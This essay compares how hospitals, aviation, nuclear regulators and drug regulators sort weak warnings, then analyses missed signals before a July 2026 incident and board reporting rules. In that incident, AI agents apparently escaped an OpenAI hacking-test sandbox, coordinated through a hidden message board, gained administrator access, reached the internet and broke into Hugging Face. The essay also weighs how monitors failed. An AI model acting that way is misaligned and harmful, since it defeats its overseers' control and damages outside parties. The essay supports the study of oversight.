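The share of useful alarms can be smaller still. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, filmed care in a children's hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 50 of the 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of recording needed action, or about 1 in 235, and nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond. A nurse who knows the child and can see that a sensor has slipped may be right to finish another task first. The typical response time also doesn't show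 how quickly nurses answered the 50 alarms that needed action.

Alarm fatigue is the fall in attention and response that comes with many false or unimportant alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 case in a well-known hospital, where a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The general evidence is weaker. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition and 27 ways of measuring the problem, most of them questionnaires. Only two publications described laboratory experiments. Much of the literature therefore records how nurses feel about alarms, and those feelings may not reflect how often they miss one.

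A study of three Swedish emergency departments suggests that people keep responding quickly to the alarms they think matter, even when alarms become more frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. Both times grew with the number of alarms. On their figures, another 100 alarms an hour would be associated with an added delay of less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

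So a ranking can keep serious alarms from getting lost among the rest, provided that somebody has ranked them correctly and kept the top category small. Milford Haven's operators had a ranking, but it put nearly nine in ten alarms in the same class. A ranking also wouldn't help with a warning like Dunn's before Three Mile Island, which reached customer service looking like a question about a plant's downtime.

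### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

In a pilot on one unit, Boston Medical Center changed the settings on heart monitors, partly by removing alarms that reset themselves before anyone came. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Staff recorded no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for resuscitation fell by half. But the pilot only compared one period with another, and resuscitation calls are rare enough on one unit that the number can halve by chance.

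Other hospitals have had less success. In a pilot in an intensive-care unit, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default alarm settings and trained the nurses, and concluded that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*). Two reviews also reached different conclusions. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, associate combined programmes with fewer useless alarms and safer monitoring. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found that the benefits varied and that it was uncertain whether they lasted.

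The best test of removing warnings is a randomised trial in Melbourne. Hospitals there put pressure pads on beds and chairs to alert nurses when a frail patient gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 wards to use fewer of these alarms or stop using them, at different dates. Few organisations decide how useful an alarm must be to justify its false alarms, but here a committee of managers and clinicians voted beforehand on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to be worth the cost and the lost sleep, and chose 2 per 1,000 patient-days.

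Wards that cut back had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days, and the trial could just rule out an increase above the committee's limit of 2. Wards that were meant to stop using alarms entirely had an estimated 0.90 more, and the true increase could have been as high as 3.68. The cuts were modest because nurses could still use an alarm if they judged it essential. The wards that cut back met their target in only 22 of 45 monthly checks.

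This trial covered 157,037 patient-days and studied a common kind of accident, but it still couldn't establish whether removing the alarms was safe. A company worried about a disaster that might happen once in twenty years can't find out by experiment whether it has cut too many warnings. It can only test its filter on smaller problems or on cases where it already knows the answer.

### More warnings with somebody to answer them

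Sending more warnings can also save lives. At a district hospital in Britain, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, or from 8.1 to 6.5 per cent. They again compared one period with a later one, so some other change may explain the fall in deaths, but the extra warnings at least did not overwhelm the team.

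Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, has nurses screen computer alerts before they reach the ward. *What do we do after the pilot is done* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, in which software in 21 hospitals looks for patients who are about to get worse. An alert goes first to specially trained nurses who work elsewhere and check the patient's records. They telephone a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, and the two review the case together before the second nurse consults a doctor. The remote nurses keep following the patient's records to make sure that somebody acts. The system handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or only about two per hospital per day.

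TechTarget reports that 15.8 per cent of patients with Kaiser's system died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4 per cent without it. Kaiser introduced the system in stages, and the researchers compared similar patients in hospitals that did and did not yet have it. The hospitals weren't randomised, and the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the software, the second reading or the follow-up. Still, few systems that sort warnings have this much evidence from actual deaths.

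Dunn's memo had no such follow-up, because it was nobody's job to check that the engineers' question got an answer.

### Directors do not work in control rooms

The participants in these studies were operators, nurses and laboratory volunteers, not directors. An operator at Milford Haven had 2.4 seconds per alarm. A director who had five hours to read 250 pages of board papers would have 72 seconds per page, far longer than the four seconds at which Stanton's participants stopped having trouble. Directors should therefore rarely miss a warning because it went by too fast.

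Directors may run out of time to act on the warnings they receive. A director can read a line about a faulty valve in a few seconds, but needs perhaps an hour of conversation to learn whether the engineer who wrote it has been overruled. If a board can hold four such conversations in a meeting, a fifth warning has to displace one of them, however clearly it is written. A board would have to work out from its own agenda how many warnings it can manage, because the alarm limits for control rooms don't show this.

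Directors also get much less feedback than nurses. A nurse who checks on a patient finds out at once whether the alarm was false, and after a hundred checks has a fair idea of how often alarms are false. A director who hears about a possible defect may never learn whether it was real. Distrust of warnings could still build up in a boardroom, but more likely because executives keep explaining that earlier ones came to nothing. That need not take hundreds of false alarms, since Elazar, Israel's chief of staff in 1973, lost his colleagues' confidence after one.

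### When a near miss looks like a success

A board could read every report carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers feel safer after near misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a failure, because they count them as successes.

In one experiment, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. Some read that the mission went well. Others read that a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft kept working because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went well, and the unlucky one lower. This is another example of outcome bias, and it shields the lucky manager,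 who most needs a warning, from criticism.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone got the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on. The paragraph made the drive feel less dangerous without changing the calculated risk.

Someone who has no idea whether a rover can survive dust should become a little more confident each time it gets through a storm, but the participants already had the failure rate. NASA's managers likewise gave more weight to a shuttle's safe landing than to its damaged O-rings.

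A near miss can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later compared two ways of reading a near miss, using examples that included hurricanes and oil drilling. According to the abstract, which Schneier quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see the event as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions.

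For a board, this could matter as much as the number of reports. A quarterly chart with 40 near misses and no injuries may leave directors more comfortable than no chart. They would need to know what stopped each near miss from becoming an accident and whether that would work again.

### Three fields that sort weak warnings

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have each spent decades on this problem, and their filters work very differently.

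| | Confidential reports in US aviation | Precursors at US nuclear plants | Reports of drug side effects in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports a year** | About 100,000 | A few hundred | More than 2 million |
| **Who has to report** | Nobody | The plants | Manufacturers; doctors and patients may |
| **What makes a report stand out** | The judgement of expert readers | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of damage to the reactor core | A drug and a side effect that appear together unusually often |

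### Confidential reports in aviation

In October 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported it to the airline, which recognized its importance and warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

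NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that made a flight less safe, except accidents and crimes. At least two analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read each report. NASA removes the names, and the FAA has promised not to use the reports to punish people. According to Issues in Science and Technology, that promise has been a key reason people send reports. ASRS accepts reports of any severity, and its analysts pick out the urgent hazards and send alerts about them to the FAA or to others who can fix them.

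Reports to ASRS grew tenfold between 1983 and 1991, while accident rates stayed about the same. A director who saw only the first trend might have thought flying was becoming much more dangerous. Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther contrast these voluntary reports with trains that pass red signals, which railways count automatically, so a rise in that count does mean more danger. The steady accident rate also makes it hard to credit ASRS with reducing accidents during those years, although accidents are so rare that a modest benefit would not show.

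A warning sent to ASRS may also change nothing. Pilots had used it to report helicopters flying too close near Washington's Reagan National Airport years before the collision there in January 2025. NASA can pass on such reports, but only the FAA could have moved the helicopter route.

Carl Macrae observed airline analysts for *Close Calls* (2014). A large airline collects thousands of reports a year, nearly all about events that hurt nobody. Macrae found that the analysts asked which protections had kept an event from becoming an accident, and whether those had worked by design or by luck. They relied little on formal estimates of probability or on how badly the event had ended. They also looked for links between minor reports, and considered a report worth following up if it did not fit their understanding of the airline, even if it seemed harmless.

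This approach is nearly the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, and it would have suited the cases of the damaged O-rings and the shuttle's foam. But Macrae described how experts sort reports and did not measure how often they sort them correctly. Airlines have become very safe over the same decades, but their aircraft and training improved along with their analysts, so their safety record can't show how well the sorting works either. The evidence for protecting people who report is somewhat better, because reports did arrive in large numbers.

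### The chance of a damaged core

Analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, assess near misses by calculating how likely an event, once it had happened, was to lead to reactor core damage.

In a simplified example, a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity, and one of its two emergency generators won't start. The other one does, and the plant comes to no harm. The analysts ask what would have happened if the remaining protections had failed as well. Suppose the second generator fails to start 2 per cent of the time, a steam-driven pump fails 5 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time nobody restores outside power soon enough. If these failures are independent, the chance of damage to the core was

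0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. If both generators had been in working order when the power failed, it would have been 1 in 250,000. A manager who has seen the lights stay on now has a reason to care about the broken generator. (The real models have many more branches, and they allow for a single fault that disables both generators.)

An event counts as a precursor if this conditional probability is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The storm in the example would be a precursor but not a significant one. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In recent years, only about a dozen events a year or fewer have qualified. Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther point out that the plants also keep their own reporting schemes to avoid losing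 milder events altogether. Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals take the opposite approach and accept almost any report, including ideas for improvements, at the risk of receiving more than they can handle.

The programme later gave the 1977 incident in Ohio, which prompted Dunn's memo, a conditional probability of about 7 per cent. A chart showing that figure would have been hard to mistake for a query about downtime. But analysts calculated the figure after Three Mile Island, when they knew that operators might cut back the water. A model built in 1977 might have left out that mistake and produced a much smaller number.

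The programme measures how serious an event was once somebody has recognised it, but gives much less help with recognising it. This was a known failure at the same plant, Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining of stainless steel to hold the pressure. Only because workers had found the hole could the analysts eventually put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made it a significant precursor. For several years before that, staff had seen acid deposits on the lid and rust clogging the plant's air filters, but had not treated them as signs of a hole.

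The probabilities are also hard to check. American power reactors have had only one large meltdown since the 1960s, which is too few to show whether events rated at 1 in 1,000 carry that risk. The limits of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 are round numbers that people agreed on. The method's chain of reasoning is better founded, because engineers can test how often generators and pumps fail and can dispute any single step.

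### Counting side effects

Medicines regulators cannot have experts closely examine each of two million reports, most of which describe something the drug may not have caused. Instead, they look for reactions reported disproportionately often with a particular drug. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which the statistician Stephen Evans and colleagues described in 2001 for use on British reports.

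Suppose a regulator has 400 reports about a new drug, and 12 of them (3 per cent) mention liver failure. Among 200,000 reports about all other drugs, 2,000 (1 per cent) mention it. The ratio of the two percentages is 3. Evans and colleagues proposed a closer look when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least 3 cases, and a chi-squared test gives at least 4, which means chance is an unlikely explanation. Here the test gives about 14, and the regulator has 12 cases where it would have expected about 4, so somebody should read the 12 reports.

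The ratio doesn't mean the drug triples the risk of liver failure. The reports don't show how many people took it, and doctors may report more after reading about a problem in the news. Reports about other drugs can also hide a signal. If a notorious medicine added 3,000 reports of liver failure to the comparison group, the background share would rise to about 2.5 per cent. The ratio for the new drug would drop to 1.2, and the alert would disappear even though the data on the new drug hadn't changed.

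The method is weakest when the harm is common anyway. Many older people have heart attacks, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Researchers needed trials to establish that danger.

Evans and colleagues tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70 per cent were side effects already known, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 per cent, or roughly 80, needed further study. The known side effects showed that the rule could find real dangers. Initial screening by computer had reduced a large database to a number of signals that a few specialists could examine.

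The cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 are conventions, much like the alarm limits at refineries, but researchers can measure how well such rules perform. In 2013 Rave Harpaz and colleagues tested several on a list of 399 pairs of a drug and a possible side effect, of which 165 were believed to be real and 234 were not. The rules separated the two groups clearly better than chance, but they missed many of the real pairs and flagged many of the others. A company could test its own filter similarly by having people sort old reports without knowing the outcomes, as long as it included enough reports that came to nothing.

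## The warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's research systems had an automatic alarm and people on call to answer it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They coordinated with one another without permission and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had come across signs of this behaviour three times in the previous seven weeks.

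### What people at OpenAI saw

Much of the trouble involved an internal store from which the agents could download software. Agents left notes for one another there and later used it to reach the internet. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August 2026. The table separates what its staff noticed at the time from what the company worked out afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did, as OpenAI later established | What staff saw and did |
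|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help | No sign that anyone noticed |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator access and took the store offline |
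| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led staff to stop the tests, and OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July |

The responders on 27 June traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test could continue. The responders apparently did not find the administrator access that agents had gained the day before, because OpenAI describes that discovery as part of the July investigation.

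The people in charge on 5 July knew less about the agents' messages than the June responders had. OpenAI says neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They blocked the flaw the agents had used and removed a shared password. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, so the repair may have looked sound. But the model that later drove the attack had trained while the first message board was in use. Agents were online again early on 8 July and had a new board that afternoon.

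*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert of 19 July, but staff did not connect the alert with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found stolen credentials that matched.

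OpenAI's technical report ends with a long table of key events. Nineteen of its entries run from 20 April to 5 July, and only the last of these describes something staff noticed at the time. A reader could easily imagine people watching the agents advance step by step for eleven weeks, which is the kind of tidy story Dekker warned about. The table includes the alert of 19 July but omits the May observation and the June alert, so readers have to look in the main text for what people could have acted on.

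### "Should" and "could"

OpenAI published two versions of its main admission on the same day. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

"Could" means only that a different response was possible, which is true of almost any accident, while "should" means that somebody fell short of a standard. Both sentences include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which fits badly with "should". Saying that people should have responded in June implies that they knew enough at the time, but if they needed hindsight to understand the signals, it is hard to blame them for missing them.

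In the post, OpenAI also concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. This wording is franker, but OpenAI left out the June alert, so readers have fewer of the facts they need to judge it.

OpenAI has not explained the difference. The choice of word could matter in court, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, while other states had asked it to preserve documents. A cautious lawyer would prefer "could" but would probably have changed the post too, so the two documents may have had different writers.

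### The employees' emails and the board

The New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards as a result. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of the Times article.

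凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for such reports, and that it was improving its practices but needed to move faster.

The emails make the executives look bad, partly because OpenAI has since confirmed the monitoring gap they discussed. The company wrote in its post that it had monitors for reading models' reasoning, but that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A deadline is also a poor answer to a question about safety, because it explains why the executives did not want to wait but does not show that the existing monitoring was good enough.

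Still, a complaint about monitoring in general is different from a report that agents are sending one another messages. Executives at a company of this size presumably receive many complaints that some team is going too fast. To judge this one fairly, somebody would have to check whether the others were as well argued.

Senior executives count as the top here, so at least one warning reached the top, and they rejected it. It is less clear what the directors knew. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's practices, but OpenAI did not mention in either of its August accounts that anyone warned this committee before the attack.

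AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people who said that employees had told top leaders and the board about other security weaknesses. These employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's secrets. For example, anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. Some thought that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

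So the board had some reason to ask hard questions about security, but nobody has shown that it heard about the agents before July. It is also still unknown whether a report about them had any way to reach the directors, which is the question from the Blue Bell case.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

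The investigators, who took no payment, did not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

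Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July, after the May observation, the June alert and the July outage. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, and Forlini both give this period. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives a longer one, starting on 26 June, which would include the alert and the outage. In either case, the investigators were studying what the agents did.

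Jackson and Ford also say the work was rushed. Three people had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries. They relied on one of OpenAI's models, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading. They got much more complete data only near the end, and Greenblatt said it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents had been trying to do.

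The published account of who knew what therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI and from employees who talked to reporters. Nobody has published an interview with the people who were on call on 27 June, or the messages they exchanged that day. By contrast, the Rogers Commission could question both Mulloy and Boisjoly in public about the same telephone call.

### The case for the on-call staff

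Someone defending the people who handled the alert would start with what they knew at the time. ExploitGym tests whether models can break into software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The alert was about a port sweep, which means trying many network connections to see which are open. Hackers do this routinely, so a hacking test might well produce it. A security team that gets such an alert probably wants to know first whether an outsider is attacking the company. Here the responders found that the activity came from OpenAI's own test.

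Agents exchanging messages may not have seemed very strange either. OpenAI trains its models to work together on some tasks, using an approved tool. It also constantly deals with models that cheat on tests, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has found. The most disturbing messages, in which agents called themselves a "swarm", date from July. In June the staff could reasonably have thought this was another case of cheating, much as the manager at the gas company thought the test bench was at fault again.

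They may also have lacked clear instructions. OpenAI has since promised rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test, which suggests that the rules in June were vague. According to 凤凰网, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models left a test environment and attacked other systems without the company knowing.

This defence depends on facts that only OpenAI has. Letting the test run would have been fairly normal if ExploitGym had set off fifty alerts in June and forty-nine had been harmless, but the staff had much less reason to be calm if this was the first alert of its kind.

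Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called OpenAI's handling of the early signs "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture". He thinks nobody who sees models messaging one another or getting onto the internet can dismiss it.

He is right that "It is only our own test" should have worried the responders, a point the defence does not address. OpenAI could run a hacking test with weakened safeguards only because the test was supposed to be sealed off, so that agents could not reach one another or the wider network. The responders found that it was not properly sealed. Thiokol's engineers faced something similar when they learned that the second O-ring might not hold.

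Two incidents are not enough evidence for Mowshowitz's charge about culture, though the emails support it a little. He also assumes that the June responders told nobody above them. OpenAI says only that the leaders handling the July incident did not know. The responders may have told a manager who did nothing, in which case much of the blame belongs higher up.

Letting the test run may have been a reasonable judgement about risk. If the team kept to itself the discovery that agents had found a way to talk to one another, that is much harder to defend, because a short message about it would have taken a few minutes and would not have delayed anybody's release.

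### Knowledge that stayed in one part of the company

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, wrote in Fortune a week after the disclosure that developers had long expected such an incident, and called this an open secret (Toner, 2026). No one could have used such a general expectation to identify which alert mattered, and Toner was writing after the event.

The May and June findings were more specific. In both cases, before anyone was harmed, staff saw agents doing something the test environment should have prevented. That makes the usual conclusion of inquiries fairly persuasive here. As with Dunn's memo, people in one part of the company had information that another part needed. Turner would have recognised the situation on 5 July, when one group was repairing software and another had already seen how the agents were using it.

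On 5 July the leaders had evidence of a serious break-in and responded firmly. If they had also known about the message board, they could have asked how so many agents had learned the same trick, and whether a model that had practised it in training would try again. They might then have kept the tests offline for longer.

This is only a possibility, since they might have asked and still decided that wiping the store was enough. The quick return of the message board also shows that stopping the test on 27 June would not have been sufficient by itself. If staff had then repaired the store and restarted the test a few days later, the agents might have found another way out, as they did in July.

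### Judging OpenAI's filter

A single missed warning is weak evidence that a filter is poor, but OpenAI's filter closed or lost at least two. In the earlier example of 100 companies, a second miss raised the chance that a filter was poor from 56 to 86 per cent, but that assumed the warnings were independent. The May observation and the June alert concerned the same kind of behaviour, and whatever led people to play down the first may have led them to play down the second. The right figure for the example would therefore lie somewhere between 56 and 86 per cent.

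There is also some evidence from outside the incident. The software analyst Patrick Wardle told the Times that his team's report of a flaw in ChatGPT got stuck in OpenAI's official reporting scheme in September. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who responded promptly. In July another security firm, Hacktron, had told OpenAI about a way into its systems. Stuckey at first disparaged the lengths the researchers had gone to, but later apologised. OpenAI paid both teams and says it acts immediately on such reports.

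Wardle's experience suggests that getting a report through the filter depended partly on knowing the right person, much as the warning at Babcock and Wilcox depended on a conversation at the water cooler. But journalists tend to hear from people whose reports were handled badly, and the filter may have handled hundreds of others well.

The five questions used for the shuttle and the Phoenix memo can be put to these warnings too.

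| | Late-May observation | Alert of 27 June | Employees' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific?** | Yes: a message board and forbidden internet access | Yes: one test, and how its agents were using the store | Partly: weak monitoring of tests |
| **Relevant expertise?** | Probably, but OpenAI has not identified the team | Yes: security responders | Unclear |
| **Contradicted a safety assumption?** | Yes: that the agents were isolated | Yes: the same | Yes: that somebody would notice trouble |
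| **Cheap check?** | Yes: look for more messages | Yes: pause one test and look further | Partly: extend existing monitors to more tests |
| **Answer?** | None known | Staff let the test continue | Executives cited the release date |

The June alert was the strongest warning by these criteria. It was as specific as Thiokol's advice against launching in the cold, and checking it would have caused little disruption. The outage a week later gives a rough idea of how little, since it interrupted OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for about two days and the company coped. The May observation comes close, but OpenAI has published only a sentence or so about it, so outsiders can't tell whether the team saw one stray note or dozens.

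The emails are harder to classify because they were less specific but reached people with the power to act. They were also about the alarm, and a company that doesn't fix its alarm will receive fewer specific warnings that would justify fixing it.

### Whether the new monitoring would have helped

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents broke into Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time. The system uses AI to check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to bypass security.

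The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, and a competent monitor that read such a sentence would raise an alarm.

But OpenAI adjusted its monitoring after the incident. In its post, OpenAI says that for its review of past runs it used "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not say whether the system now in use includes those improvements, though it probably does. If so, the company was testing the monitor on a case that had helped to shape it. The result would then show that the monitor can recognise this incident, but would be much weaker evidence that it could recognise a different one.

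OpenAI has also not published a false-alarm rate. Without one, the claim that a monitor would have raised the alarm means little, because a monitor that flags every run would have raised it too. The company reviewed millions of runs after the attack. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a million runs would produce 100 false alarms, which would take staff 50 hours to check at half an hour each. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, there would be 10,000 false alarms, and the people on call would probably soon start to ignore them, as the operators at Longford did.

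OpenAI also says that the filters on its public products would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. They presumably would have, since they look for dangerous hacking and ExploitGym is a hacking test. But they might well have flagged an honest attempt at the test too, so we can't tell from this claim whether they could have picked out the agents that were escaping.

OpenAI already had more than a day's notice. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the May observation more than six weeks before. In both cases people noticed the behaviour, and in June they understood a fair amount of it. An earlier alarm would have helped only if the person who received it had reacted differently. That might happen now, because OpenAI tells staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. The improvement would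 then come largely from this instruction, though the monitor would still be needed to raise the alert.

OpenAI could test its claim more fairly by running the monitor as it stood in June, before anyone had tuned it, on everything the models did that month. Reviewers who did not know which runs belonged to the incident would then sort the alarms into serious and harmless ones. The count would show whether an alarm about the message board would have stood out or been one of hundreds. It would also give some idea of how unusual the behaviour was, which would help to settle how far to blame the on-call staff.

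In late September, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the company's newer safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed when they happened. This suggests that recognising the last incident was easier than recognising new ones, but it does not refute the claim about July, since OpenAI may have changed the monitoring again in between and some of the missed cases may have been old. The company then paused training of its most advanced models, and a few days later, after researchers had raised safety concerns, it decided not to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This time a warning reached people who could act on it, and they did, though nobody may ever find out whether it was a false alarm.

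## How the board of an AI developer could sort risk warnings

An OpenAI employee who sees AI agents leaving messages for one another can report it to a manager, the compliance team, an anonymous hotline or the authorities in California. Very few published rules require the company to pass such a report to its directors, and the clearest one allows the company three months to do so.

### What directors are supposed to receive

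At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. Below it, a Safety Advisory Group of company safety leaders assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers OpenAI's duties under Californian and European rules, commits the company to showing the committee any material change to the framework. It also commits OpenAI to escalating incidents "as appropriate" under an internal response plan, but does not specify which ones the committee will hear about.

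Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), employees should normally raise AI safety concerns in the course of their work, and can go to the compliance team, by name or anonymously, if that fails. The team consults experts and decides whether to pass the concern to senior leaders, the advisory group or the board committee. It aims to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. Employees who report misconduct should get an update within 30 days, but the policy has no such deadline for safety concerns.

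By that test, the executives who told two employees that testing had to keep up with the release schedule may have done nothing wrong. They had the authority to decide, and they had learned from the emails about the gap in monitoring. Compliance would also need to ask whether the executives' answer dealt with the danger.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets a firmer minimum. It requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report internally that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public or break the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in a report.

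Quarterly reporting is slow for this kind of warning. If the company shares reports with directors every 91 days, a report that arrives on a random day has a 15 per cent chance of reaching them within two weeks. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face. Directors would have had about a 50 per cent chance of seeing something noticed in late May before the break-in.

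The bar for reporting a danger is also high. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Few people in May would have thought a message board for agents posed such a risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out two further gaps. First, only employees responsible for dealing with serious incidents can report such risks under the law, and it is unclear who counts as one. Second, employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if managers identified and punished them.

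According to LawAI, developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code's reporting deadlines are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of it. Signatories also commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing these risks, managing them and checking that the management works. For Europe, OpenAI has given the oversight role to the directors of its Irish subsidiary.

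Anthropic, a rival developer, set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required a senior employee, the responsible scaling officer, to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk.

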